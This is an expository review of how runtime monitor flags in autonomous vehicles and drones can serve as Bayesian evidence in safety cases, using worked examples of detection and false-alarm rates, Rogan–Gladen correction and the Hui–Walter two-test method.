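# Constraint-violation indicators as evidence in Bayesian safety cases for autonomous systems

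## Safety cases, runtime monitors and residual risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British oil, gas and railway industries adopted the practice in the 1990s, and international standards for railways and cars now recommend it. Makers of autonomous systems, such as driverless taxis, delivery drones, aircraft that taxi without a pilot and uncrewed ships, have started using it more recently. These systems run software monitors that raise a flag when the system breaks a safety rule or is about to, for example when another vehicle comes too close. Engineers want to know how much weight the record of these flags, collected over months of operation, should carry as evidence. They can calculate this with Bayesian reasoning, which uses probability theory to revise a belief as evidence arrives,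 provided that certain assumptions hold.

### What a safety case contains

*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) describes the core of a safety case as a hierarchy of arguments. The premises of each argument are the conclusions of arguments one level down, except at the bottom, where claims rest directly on evidence such as test results. If every step holds and the bottom claims are true, then the top claim, usually some version of "the system is acceptably safe", is also true.

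*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) offers a safety case template for autonomous systems. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The template splits this into a claim about operation inside a defined set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, and a claim about excursions outside them. Engineers often call this set the operational design domain (ODD). For operation inside the ODD, the developers list the scenarios in which the system could cause harm and show that the design deals with each one.

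None of this yields certainty. Nešić and colleagues point out that testing never covers everything, test tools make errors, and people misread results. Some researchers have therefore proposed giving each claim a probability that expresses the degree of belief in it, and accepting the claim once that probability passes a threshold. Flags from a running system can then serve as evidence that raises or lowers the probability.

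Regulators now want both a safety argument and evidence from operation. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations centre on a safety case, which must show that any remaining risk is below an "unreasonable" level, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained of the draft. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment. The binding version is not yet in force. Under a notification of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

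### Why a sound case can stop being true

The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues covers only work that developers do before deployment, but many later changes can invalidate the safety argument. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, mention shifts in the data that a machine-learning component receives, changing requirements, and new technology around the system.

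A less visible route is practical drift. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) illustrates it with an aircraft that follows the runway centreline by camera. The original safety case assumes that a safeguard disengages the camera system once the aircraft has strayed a set distance. Suppose the operator lets the safeguard wait a little longer in good weather to get more aircraft through the runway per hour. No aircraft leaves the runway, so the operator keeps the delay and perhaps also widens the permitted distance from the centreline. Each change breaks a requirement that the safety case claimed to meet. But without an accident, nobody thinks of the changes as violations, and the uneventful months look like proof that the system is safe.

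Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, are an example of a system that changed after deployment. In the autumn of 2025 the cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which Texas law forbids. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the resulting recall covered software from the release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November. The affected versions began with an update to a service already in operation, so a safety case written in July would have described an earlier version of the software.

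### What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor compares a quantity that the system measures or predicts during operation with a threshold and outputs a true-or-false signal, called an indicator or flag. A proximity flag fires when the measured distance to an object falls below a set value. A threat flag fires when an object's predicted motion would bring it too close within a set time. A constraint is a condition that the system must satisfy, and a breach is an actual violation of that constraint, whether or not any flag fired.

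A monitor has access only to observations, so it raises some false alarms and misses some breaches. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) formally describes the difficulty. The constraint applies to the system's true path through its states, and in general it cannot be restated in terms of observations without losing precision.

A flag's immediate use is to trigger a protective response, such as the car braking, the drone climbing, or a person taking over. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports a survey in which 34 respondents answered a question about how violations are handled. Notifying a human operator was the most common method (30%), ahead of handing over control (20%) and autonomous action (16%). *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends giving every monitored condition a required response and a deadline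 for that response, since an alarm is useless once the last chance to intervene safely has passed.

Engineers can also count constraint-violation flags and compare the count with a claim in the safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls a metric tied to a claim in this way a safety performance indicator. A dynamic safety case is one that its owners revise as such evidence comes in. A component can build up this evidence without controlling the vehicle. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes running components in shadow mode, where their outputs have no effect on safety but engineers can still collect and check them.

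When a runtime monitor is used for protection, it is usually better to err on the side of raising an alarm. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* defines a class of "cautious" monitors whose risk estimates are at least as high as those of an ideal monitor. But counting every alarm from such a monitor as a violation would probably overstate how often the system breaks its constraints.

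### Residual risk and the target level of safety

Residual risk is the probability and severity of the harm that remains after all safety measures are in place. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define it as an expected value, which for a list of separate scenarios is a weighted sum:

residual risk = Σ P(x) · f(x)

Here x is a scenario (a sequence of events), P(x) is its probability, and f(x) measures how bad it is. In the simplest version, f(x) is 1 for an unsafe scenario and 0 for a safe one, and the sum is the failure rate. P(x) depends on the surroundings as well as the machine, so the same car can have different residual risks in Phoenix and Oslo.

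Suppose, as an invented example, that one drone flight in a thousand passes too close to another aircraft without causing harm (severity 0). One in 100,000 ends in a collision over open ground, with an average of 0.01 serious injuries, and one in ten million ends in a collision over a crowd, with an average of 2. The close passes contribute nothing to residual risk, the open-ground collisions contribute 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷, and the crowd collisions contribute 10⁻⁷ × 2 = 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is 3 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per flight, two-thirds of it from crowd collisions, which the operator may never see. Nearly all correct proximity flags come from close passes, so using those flags as evidence about harm requires a further argument about how often a close pass turns into a collision.

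A target level of safety is the highest probability of a given harm, per unit of exposure, that an authority will accept. Denney and Pai give the example of one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. He et al. cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. These figures can't be used to rank the machines by safety because their units differ.

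The UN rules for cars use a competent and careful human driver as the standard, according to the summary in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules set no figure, so someone must express that driver's performance as a number before any calculation can show that a car meets the standard, and Bayesian reasoning doesn't help with choosing it.

### Bayes' rule, the Beta distribution and the Bayesian network

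Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. The belief before the evidence is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In an example with invented numbers, one encounter in 1,000 involves a breach, and a flag is 90 times more probable with a breach than without one. A flag then raises the odds of a breach from 1:999 to 90:999, which is a probability of about 8%.

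That works for yes-or-no questions. A rate, such as the fraction of encounters in which a drone breaches its minimum distance, can take any value from 0 to 1, and a belief about it has to spread over the whole range. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, α and β, whose height at a rate p is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1−p)^(β−1)

Its mean is α/(α+β), and for a given mean the curve gets narrower as α+β grows. In an update, each trial in which the event happens adds 1 to α, and every other trial adds 1 to β. In an illustrative calculation by Denney and Pai, a safeguard works in 24 of 32 tests before deployment, which gives a Beta(24, 8) belief about its success rate, with a mean of 0.75. It then works 6 times out of 10 in operation, so the belief becomes Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 0.71.

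The addition is valid only if every trial has the same probability of success and the outcomes are independent. Herd and colleagues object that machine-learning components rarely meet these conditions. A camera-based system, for example, is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather, and a single overall rate can hide the failures in rain if it also includes many successes in clear weather.

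Where several uncertain quantities bear on one another, a Bayesian network keeps track of them. In the definition that Nešić and colleagues give, it is a graph with one node per variable and arrows that never form a loop. Each variable X carries a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any combination of values:

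P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Fixing one variable at its observed value then updates the probabilities of the others. For example, a node for "object too close" might have arrows to a proximity flag and a threat flag. When the proximity flag fires, it becomes more probable that the object is too close, and so more probable that the threat flag will fire. Leaving out an arrow between the two flags is also an assumption, because it means they are related only through the true state of the encounter.

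### Belief about an encounter and belief about a system

Flags can help answer both whether the current encounter is dangerous and how often the system breaches its constraints, two questions that are easily confused. Denney and Pai separate them by time span. Runtime risk assessment happens within a mission, such as a single taxi operation, while operational risk is revised between missions, over the life of the system and possibly across a whole fleet.

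The belief about an encounter concerns something that is true or false and will be over in seconds. The odds form of Bayes' rule fits it, and what hangs on it is whether to brake. The belief about a system concerns a rate, so it calls for something like a Beta distribution, and what hangs on it is whether the fleet should be on the road. One event can push the two in opposite directions. Say a threat flag fires, the car brakes, and the gap reopens. For those few seconds a strong belief in danger was quite right. In the long-run record, the same episode is one more occasion on which the brakes worked, which is good news about the brakes. (It may also be one more occasion on which the car needed them, which is bad news about its planning.)

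Repeated violations can inform belief about a system, as they did when Waymo's self-driving cars passed school buses in Austin, Texas. Any single pass might have been a fluke on an empty street. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported that the school district had counted 19 by 20 November 2025, an average of 1.5 a week. Five of the 19 came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. At the average rate, about three would be expected in those fifteen days. The five passes therefore give no support to the claim that the fix had worked, though they are too few to show that the problem had got worse.

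When Waymo announced the recall in December, it said that it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that the violations continued after the recall, and the count stood at 23 when the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation on 23 January. Four more violations in nine weeks is a slower pace, but those weeks included the winter holidays. The figures also omit how many stopped buses the cars met, so one can calculate incidents per week but not the chance of a violation per encounter.

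### From flag to claim

A flag alone is not enough to support a safety claim. Inferring breaches from flags requires the detection rate, which is the probability that the flag fires when there is a breach, and the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that it fires when there is none.

Estimating the probability of harm from breaches requires a model of the events that connect them. Denney and Pai use a bow-tie diagram, which traces threats (such as obscured runway markings) to a hazard (the aircraft is too far from the centreline) and then to a consequence (it leaves the runway). Safety measures along this path, called barriers, can each stop the sequence. Disengaging the camera system is a barrier before the hazard, and emergency braking is one after it. The probability of harm depends on how often the threats arise and how often the barriers fail to stop them.

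The last step compares that probability with the target level of safety, and asks how strongly one believes that the system meets it.

In Austin, it was easy to confirm that a flagged event was a breach, because the flags were recordings from cameras mounted on the buses and anyone could watch them. Estimating the risk of harm from these breaches is much harder. In one recording, a car passes a stopped bus immediately after a student has got clear of the car, but no number of such recordings directly shows how often a car would pass before the student was clear.

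## What a constraint-violation indicator records

In Austin, people judged from recordings whether a car had broken the law. A runtime monitor can't make such judgements, so engineers have to decide beforehand which quantity it compares with which threshold and how to count the results. Those decisions determine what a flag is evidence of.

### The parts of an indicator

Denney and Pai build indicators in layers, starting with measures, which are directly observable quantities in the system, its surroundings or its development. Engineers calculate metrics from measures and other metrics. An indicator compares a metric with a threshold over a stated exposure (a length of time or a number of events) and outputs true or false.

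Denney and Pai set a target of one sideways runway departure per million taxi operations. The metric is the number of departures, the threshold is 1 and the exposure is a million operations. They then suppose that a tenth of all operations take place at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility, and define a separate indicator for those conditions of at most one departure in 100,000 operations. The threshold is still 1, but the permitted rate is ten times as high, so a threshold means little without its exposure. An aircraft that only just met the second indicator would use up the whole allowance under the overall target in bad conditions, leaving none for the other nine-tenths of its operations.

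The exposure can also be a single reading. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a monitor on a real test vehicle that switches off automated driving and warns the safety driver when the speed exceeds 40 km/h, or when the steering angle exceeds 175° at more than 25.2 km/h. Each comparison produces a flag. The number of flags in a month is a new metric, and it needs its own threshold before it can count for or against a claim.

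### A drone with two flags

A hypothetical delivery drone must stay at least 10 m from every other object in the air. Its cameras estimate the positions and velocities of nearby objects. A proximity flag fires when the measured separation is below 10 m. A threat flag fires when an object outside that distance would come within 10 m in the next 8 seconds if neither the object nor the drone changed course or speed. Each flag counts at most once per encounter, because a measurement that fluctuates between 9.9 m and 10.1 m could otherwise set off the proximity flag a dozen times in one pass.

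A flag, a breach, a hazard and harm are different things, and each can occur without the next. If the cameras place a gull at 9 m when it is really 13 m away, the proximity flag fires without a breach. If another drone flies 9 m away on a diverging course, there is a breach but hardly a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. (Denney and Pai's bow-tie diagram instead treats the breach itself as the hazard.)

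Hazards often pass without harm. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews, none of which had been definitively linked to an injury (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). Standards also define harm differently. The car standard ISO 26262 includes only injury to people, while UL 4600 uses the term "losses" and includes damage to property and the environment.

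Harm can also occur without a flag. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. A proximity monitor that relied on the same tracking would have had no distance to compare with its threshold.

### Present distance and predicted distance

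A proximity flag needs only the current separation. A threat flag also needs a motion model, which is an assumption about how the object will move, and the usual assumption is constant velocity. Let p be the object's position relative to the drone and v its relative velocity. Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, give the two standard quantities:

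time to closest approach = −(p · v) / |v|²

distance at closest approach = |v × p| / |v|

In two dimensions, p · v is pₓvₓ + pᵧvᵧ, and v × p is vₓpᵧ − vᵧpₓ. Suppose an object is 60 m ahead of the drone and 6 m to one side, and the gap ahead is closing at 12 m/s. The object will be closest in 720/144 = 5 seconds, at a distance of 72/12 = 6 m. The proximity flag stays off because the object is still 60 m away, but the threat flag fires because the object will cross the 10 m boundary in about 4.3 seconds.

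Monitors for cars often use a simpler quantity, the time to collision. *EvoEye* (2026) includes a monitor of this kind in its comparison. For a car directly behind another, the time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 20 m gap closing at 5 m/s gives 4 seconds.

A small distance at closest approach doesn't by itself show a future conflict. After two drones pass each other, the formula still returns a small number as they fly apart, even though their closest approach is in the past. Dietrich and colleagues simulated two craft on parallel courses with uncertain positions and velocities. The distance test alone marked 43% of 10,000 sampled states as collisions. Also requiring the closest approach to lie in the future reduced the figure to 21%.

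Even together, the two quantities can mislead. *Forecast-Driven MPC for Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) declares a threat when the distance at closest approach is within a threshold and the time to it is between zero and a set horizon. With the drone's numbers (10 m and 8 seconds), this rule would detect an object approaching head-on at 1 m/s too late. The closest approach would be less than 8 seconds away only once the object was within 8 m, after the breach had begun. Dietrich and colleagues derive a fuller condition that also checks the predicted distance at the end of the horizon, which would fire at 18 m, 8 seconds before the breach.

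The motion model is the weakest part of a threat flag. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon et al., 2026) discusses the problem for Amazon's delivery drones, which can reliably detect other aircraft only within a kilometre and have seconds to react. The paper's constant-velocity model roughly fits a pilot who hasn't noticed the drone. But patrol helicopters and hobbyists' paramotors fly low and turn more often than aircraft cruising at altitude. Cameras also measure an object's direction much better than its distance, and distance errors carry over into the estimated velocity. In the invented encounter above, a sideways-velocity error of 1 m/s could move the predicted miss from 6 m to 11 m and keep the threat flag from firing.

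Dietrich and colleagues found a similar effect in a crossing encounter. Using the best estimate of the other craft's position and velocity, they predicted no collision at any velocity their own craft might have had. Yet 19% of the sampled combinations of position and velocity did lead to a collision. They sampled evenly within fixed limits, so the 19% is a share of the possibilities, not a probability.

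Engineers can check a proximity flag against a better measurement of the same distance. A threat flag is about what would have happened without intervention, which they cannot observe once the drone swerves. Callari and colleagues therefore simulate the same set of encounters with and without the avoidance manoeuvre, then divide the number of unsafe passes with the manoeuvre by the number without it.

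### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 describes safety performance indicators (SPIs) broadly, as performance metrics that relate specifically to safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, the engineer Philip Koopman considers this too general, giving the example of how smoothly a car corners, which matters for comfort but may have little to do with crashes. Koopman's stricter version requires a measured metric, a threshold for it, and a claim in the safety case that depends on comparing the two. A camera's 1% miss rate is therefore not an SPI until someone has worked out how low the rate needs to be, given the vehicle's other sensors. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the stricter wording as the standard's own, so UL 4600 seems to have adopted it.

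By this definition, neither of the drone's flags is an SPI. A limit on proximity flags per thousand flights would be one if the safety case linked it to the claim that the drone keeps its distance. Unlike a flag, which is true when something has gone wrong, an SPI is false when its threshold has been violated.

An SPI violation may not require any individual vehicle to act. Koopman imagines a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million km. A single incident may be within this budget, and only the history of the whole fleet can show whether there have been too many. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) calls this longer-term check safety performance monitoring, to distinguish it from the safety monitoring that a vehicle does as it drives.

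SPIs can be leading or lagging. A lagging indicator counts bad outcomes that have already happened, such as collisions. A leading indicator gives warning before a serious loss, for example by counting failed pedestrian detections or unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Herd and Heinemann evaluate leading indicators over a window of recent operation, and describe lagging ones as rates based on accumulated statistics. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing predictions from the leading metrics with later results from the lagging ones, so that engineers can recalibrate the predictions.

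Whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on which event it is compared with. A count of the drone's breaches is a lagging indicator of lost separation but a leading indicator of collisions. It is useful as a leading indicator only if breaches and collisions tend to rise and fall together.

### Deriving monitors from the argument

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose using the safety case to decide what to monitor, whereas engineers often monitor whatever data they have. For each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask what could defeat it in operation. They record each answer as a challenge claim and name the counter-evidence that would support it. They then specify what to monitor, the criterion for judging it, and the trigger that marks the counter-evidence as present.

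One claim in their example is that a car's object-detection component meets its safety requirement. Its performance on the road might turn out worse than the requirement demands, and a count of missed pedestrians would reveal this. Changes to the software, the camera or the surroundings could undermine the argument too, so the list of monitors goes well beyond sensors:

| Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
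|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian detections across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in testing |
| Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours | Images outside the range of the test data |
| Camera calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| Software version | Change to the object-detection software | An unapproved version is running |

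In the example, the car had done much better in testing than required. A miss rate 10% above the test result would still satisfy the requirement, but it would show that the test results no longer predicted performance on the road. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use this trigger to start an investigation, which may show that other sensors are making up for the misses.

A car can't count the pedestrians it fails to detect, at least not at the time. Someone has to find them later, or another sensor has to detect them. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) suggests proxies that a car can measure while driving, such as the perception model's estimates of its uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. The safety case then needs an argument that the proxy changes with the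 miss rate.

Laxman and colleagues use experts' doubts to decide where indicators are needed. For a system that guides cars through construction zones, experts rated how far they accepted each bottom-level claim and how much information they had about it. Claims with an uncertainty above 0.2 then went through a round of objections and replies, and those that only field data could settle received SPIs. The most uncertain claim, that the steering and speed controls were well defined, led to two SPIs, one for the controls' upper limit and one for the lower.

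Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the objection. Ratiu and colleagues add that a claim can be false while its SPI remains true, and that a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an SPI. They propose an extra monitor to detect losses that occur without a lower-level SPI violation. It would expose a gap in the indicators, but only after a loss.

### What a flag leaves out

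When a monitor turns a distance into a flag, most of the information is lost. The drone's proximity flag gives the same output for a pass at 9.9 m as for one at 1 m, and it stays off whether the object is 10.1 m or 200 m away. If the closest passes on five successive days were 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10.5 m, the trend would be worrying, but no flag would be recorded. The flag also doesn't record how long a breach lasted or how fast the object was moving. Herd and colleagues similarly criticise runtime monitors in general for typically reporting only whether a constraint is violated, with no measure of confidence in the probability of failure.

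Some monitors record the margin. *Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks drones near no-fly zones and converts the predicted margin into a risk score between 0 and 1. As the risk rises, the response escalates from closer surveillance to a formal alert and then to emergency measures. Stored margins can also help engineers estimate how often breaches would lead to harm.

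Flags are still useful because they are easy to count and because a true-or-false output fits a claim that is either true or false. Storing the distance as well as the flag is probably sensible, because nobody can recover the distance later.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the drone's operator finds the 10 m limit inconvenient and resets the proximity flag to 8 m. Passes at 9 m no longer appear in the record, so the record improves even though the drone flies exactly as before. Denney and Pai's rule is that the metric should stay the same when operators relax a safeguard, so that it keeps counting violations of the original requirement. If there are good reasons for an 8 m limit, the operator should change the constraint in the safety case and defend the change. Comparing old flights with new ones under the new limit would require the stored distances.

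Next, suppose that a paraglider flies up to the drone while it hovers, and the separation falls below 10 m. The drone did nothing wrong, but there was a breach, so the flag was correct. Koopman and Widen similarly define losses as occurring regardless of who is to blame. Fault matters when engineers decide which part of the safety case the breach counts against. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) describes an autonomous ferry that is guaranteed to keep a safe minimum distance from obstacles, provided that certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. If a speedboat behaves in a way that one of those assumptions rules out, the ferry can lose its separation without breaking its guarantee. The breach is then evidence against that assumption, and an operator who deletes every breach that was someone else's fault loses this evidence.

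The third case is a rule that no monitor covers. A robotaxi that stops in the road as a precaution may be well clear of everything around it, so its proximity and threat flags stay off even if it is blocking a fire engine. Koopman and Widen suggest writing explicit constraints for such side effects. For example, a rule could require a car to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the car's software calculates. Until engineers build a monitor for that rule, a month without flags is no evidence that the car stays out of the way of fire engines.

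### Safety as a set of constraints

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen instead propose defining a system as acceptably safe if it satisfies a set of constraints. These will usually include a limit on total risk, but others may come from law or ethics.

Koopman and Widen's reason is that some outcomes would be unacceptable even if total risk fell. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they imagine automated vehicles that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. A less extreme case is the recall of a real driving system whose programming let it roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They argue that even if a study showed that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall, people would probably still consider it unreasonable to automate a violation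 of traffic law.

If safety is only a matter of total risk, a breach matters only as a sign of possible harm, so a rolling stop at an empty junction hardly matters. If safety means satisfying constraints, the same stop is itself a failure, and a flag that correctly records it is direct evidence against the safety claim. However, flags on individual vehicles can't cover every such constraint. For example, a constraint against concentrating risk on vulnerable communities needs a fleet-wide metric. Of the 74 incidents that the San Francisco fire department reported, 11 took place around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

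Koopman and Widen accept that some constraints might reduce a system's net benefits, possibly including its net safety. Their proposal also still requires probability. A drone that shares the air with gulls and paragliders will sometimes come within 10 m of one, so in practice satisfying the constraint has to mean breaching it rarely enough, and someone must decide how rarely.

McGeorge and Glomsrud apply the constraint view to all complex systems, not only autonomous ones. They attribute risk to uncertainty about whether a system's guarantees and assumptions hold, and say that the risk would be zero if everyone could be certain that they did. This is true only of harms that some guarantee covers. For example, a drone that never came within 10 m of another aircraft could still injure someone by dropping a parcel on them.

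## How reliable a single indicator must be

The drone's proximity flag relies on a measured distance, which is sometimes wrong. The detection rate (how often the flag fires when there is a breach) and the false-alarm rate (how often it fires when there is none) describe the resulting errors. Much of the mathematics comes from medical testing, where "sensitivity" means the detection rate and "specificity" means one minus the false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

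### What one flag shows

Suppose that the drone breaches its limit in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and that the proximity flag has a detection rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. (The drone's numbers are all hypothetical.) The likelihood ratio is 95, which sounds like strong evidence. But by Bayes' rule, the probability of a breach after a flag is only

(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

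For example, in 100,000 encounters, the drone would breach its limit in 100, and the flag would detect 95 of those breaches. It would also raise a false alarm in 1% of the 99,900 encounters without a breach, or 999 times. Only 95 of the 1,094 flags would be correct.

The base rate is the share of encounters that involve a breach. If it were 1 in 10, the same flag would make a breach 91% probable. At 1 in 100 the probability would be 49%, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be below 1%. Nearly all flags from a very safe drone are therefore false, even if the monitor is good. HealthKnowledge, a public-health education site, calls the probability of a breach given a flag the positive predictive value.

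Even if the monitor caught every breach, the probability that a flag is right would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 instead would raise it to 90%. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the false-alarm rate is below the detection rate multiplied by the prior odds of a breach, which is about 0.00095 here. This limit falls as breaches become rarer.

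How much this matters depends on how the flag is used. An 8.7% chance that something is within 10 m may be ample reason to swerve, if a needless swerve does little harm. But an operator who counted every flag as a breach would report nearly eleven times as many breaches as occurred. The absence of a flag is also informative, because it lowers the probability of a breach to about 1 in 20,000.

The error rates also have to refer to the same unit as the count. Suppose the monitor checks the distance ten times a second during an 8-second encounter, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, 55% of breach-free encounters would contain at least one false alarm. Errors tend to repeat from one image to the next, so the real figure would be lower, but engineers can't calculate it from the rate per check alone. *Catching One in Five* (2026) has this problem with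 a language model that checks AI agents' transactions. The detection rate of about 0.2 applies to patterns of failure, but the flags apply to single turns in a conversation, so the paper presents its corrected failure rates only as rough illustrations.

### Correcting a count of flags

Let b be the share of encounters with a breach, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Flags come from detected breaches and from false alarms, so the expected share of encounters with a flag is

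p = d·b + f·(1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (p − f) / (d − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The paper shows that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

Suppose the drone's operator has recorded 200 flags in 10,000 encounters. The formula gives (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0106, or about 106 breaches. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.015, the estimate falls to about 53. If it is 0.02, false alarms account for all the flags and the estimate is zero. An error in the detection rate changes the estimate much less. With a detection rate of 0.85 instead of 0.95, the estimate rises only from 106 to 119. This is because the false-alarm rate applies to almost all of the 10,000 encounters, while the detection rate applies only to the few with a breach.

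In practice engineers have to estimate both rates, and the uncertainty carries over into the corrected count. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance, which in the drone's notation is

[ p(1 − p)/n + d(1 − d)b²/m + f(1 − f)(1 − b)²/r ] / (d − f)²

Here n is the number of encounters in the record. Engineers estimated the detection rate from m known breaches and the false-alarm rate from r known breach-free encounters. With m = 100 and r = 1,000, the standard error of the drone's count is about 36 breaches, so a 95% interval runs from about 35 to 178. The false-alarm rate term contributes 83% of the variance.

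It is therefore better to do most of the checking on encounters without a breach. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an adaptive way to divide such checking to shorten the interval.

An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how imprecise a corrected rate can be when the sample is small. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduces this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is so large because the false-alarm rate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

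If the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, flags are equally common with and without a breach, and the formula divides by zero. When the two rates are close, the estimate is unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

The formula can also give a negative number, such as minus 21 breaches for 80 flags in 10,000 encounters and a false-alarm rate of 0.01. This may be chance, but it can also mean that the false-alarm rate came from conditions unlike those of the real flights. Rounding the estimate up to zero would hide this possible mismatch.

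An absence of flags is no easier to interpret, because a monitor that can't detect some type of breach won't flag it however often it occurs. *Catching One in Five* describes a batch in which the language model flagged nothing, and concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people label some cases independently.

### One count and three unknowns

The 200 flags fit 106 breaches with a 1% false-alarm rate and 10 breaches with a 1.9% false-alarm rate equally well. The record gives only the share of encounters with a flag, which depends on three unknowns: the breach rate and the two error rates. More flights would make the share more precise but would not separate the two explanations. Bayes' rule still yields an answer with a prior on each unknown, but how that answer divides the flags between breaches and false alarms will depend on the priors, however long the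 record becomes.

A second flag can help. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate everything, without anyone knowing who is really ill, if researchers apply both to the same people in two populations. In each population the two tests have four joint outcomes (both positive, both negative, and two ways to disagree). The four shares must add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers. If the error rates are the same in both populations, the count goes as follows:

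| Flags | Populations | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

With one flag, adding populations never closes the gap, because each one brings a new unknown breach rate along with its new number.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 in a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 72% in the sanatorium had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases respectively. The researchers who collected the sanatorium data had separately reported that the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, some of whom may have been in the sanatorium sample. The two sets of figures agree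 well, but they cover only missed cases, not false alarms.

The method assumes that the disease is more common in one population than in the other, and that each test's error rates are the same in both. It also assumes that the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that once a person's true state is known, the result of one test gives no further information about the result of the other. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, so two skin tests are an odd example. The equations also have a second solution in which the sick and the healthy are swapped, and ruling it out requires assuming that at least one test is better than chance.

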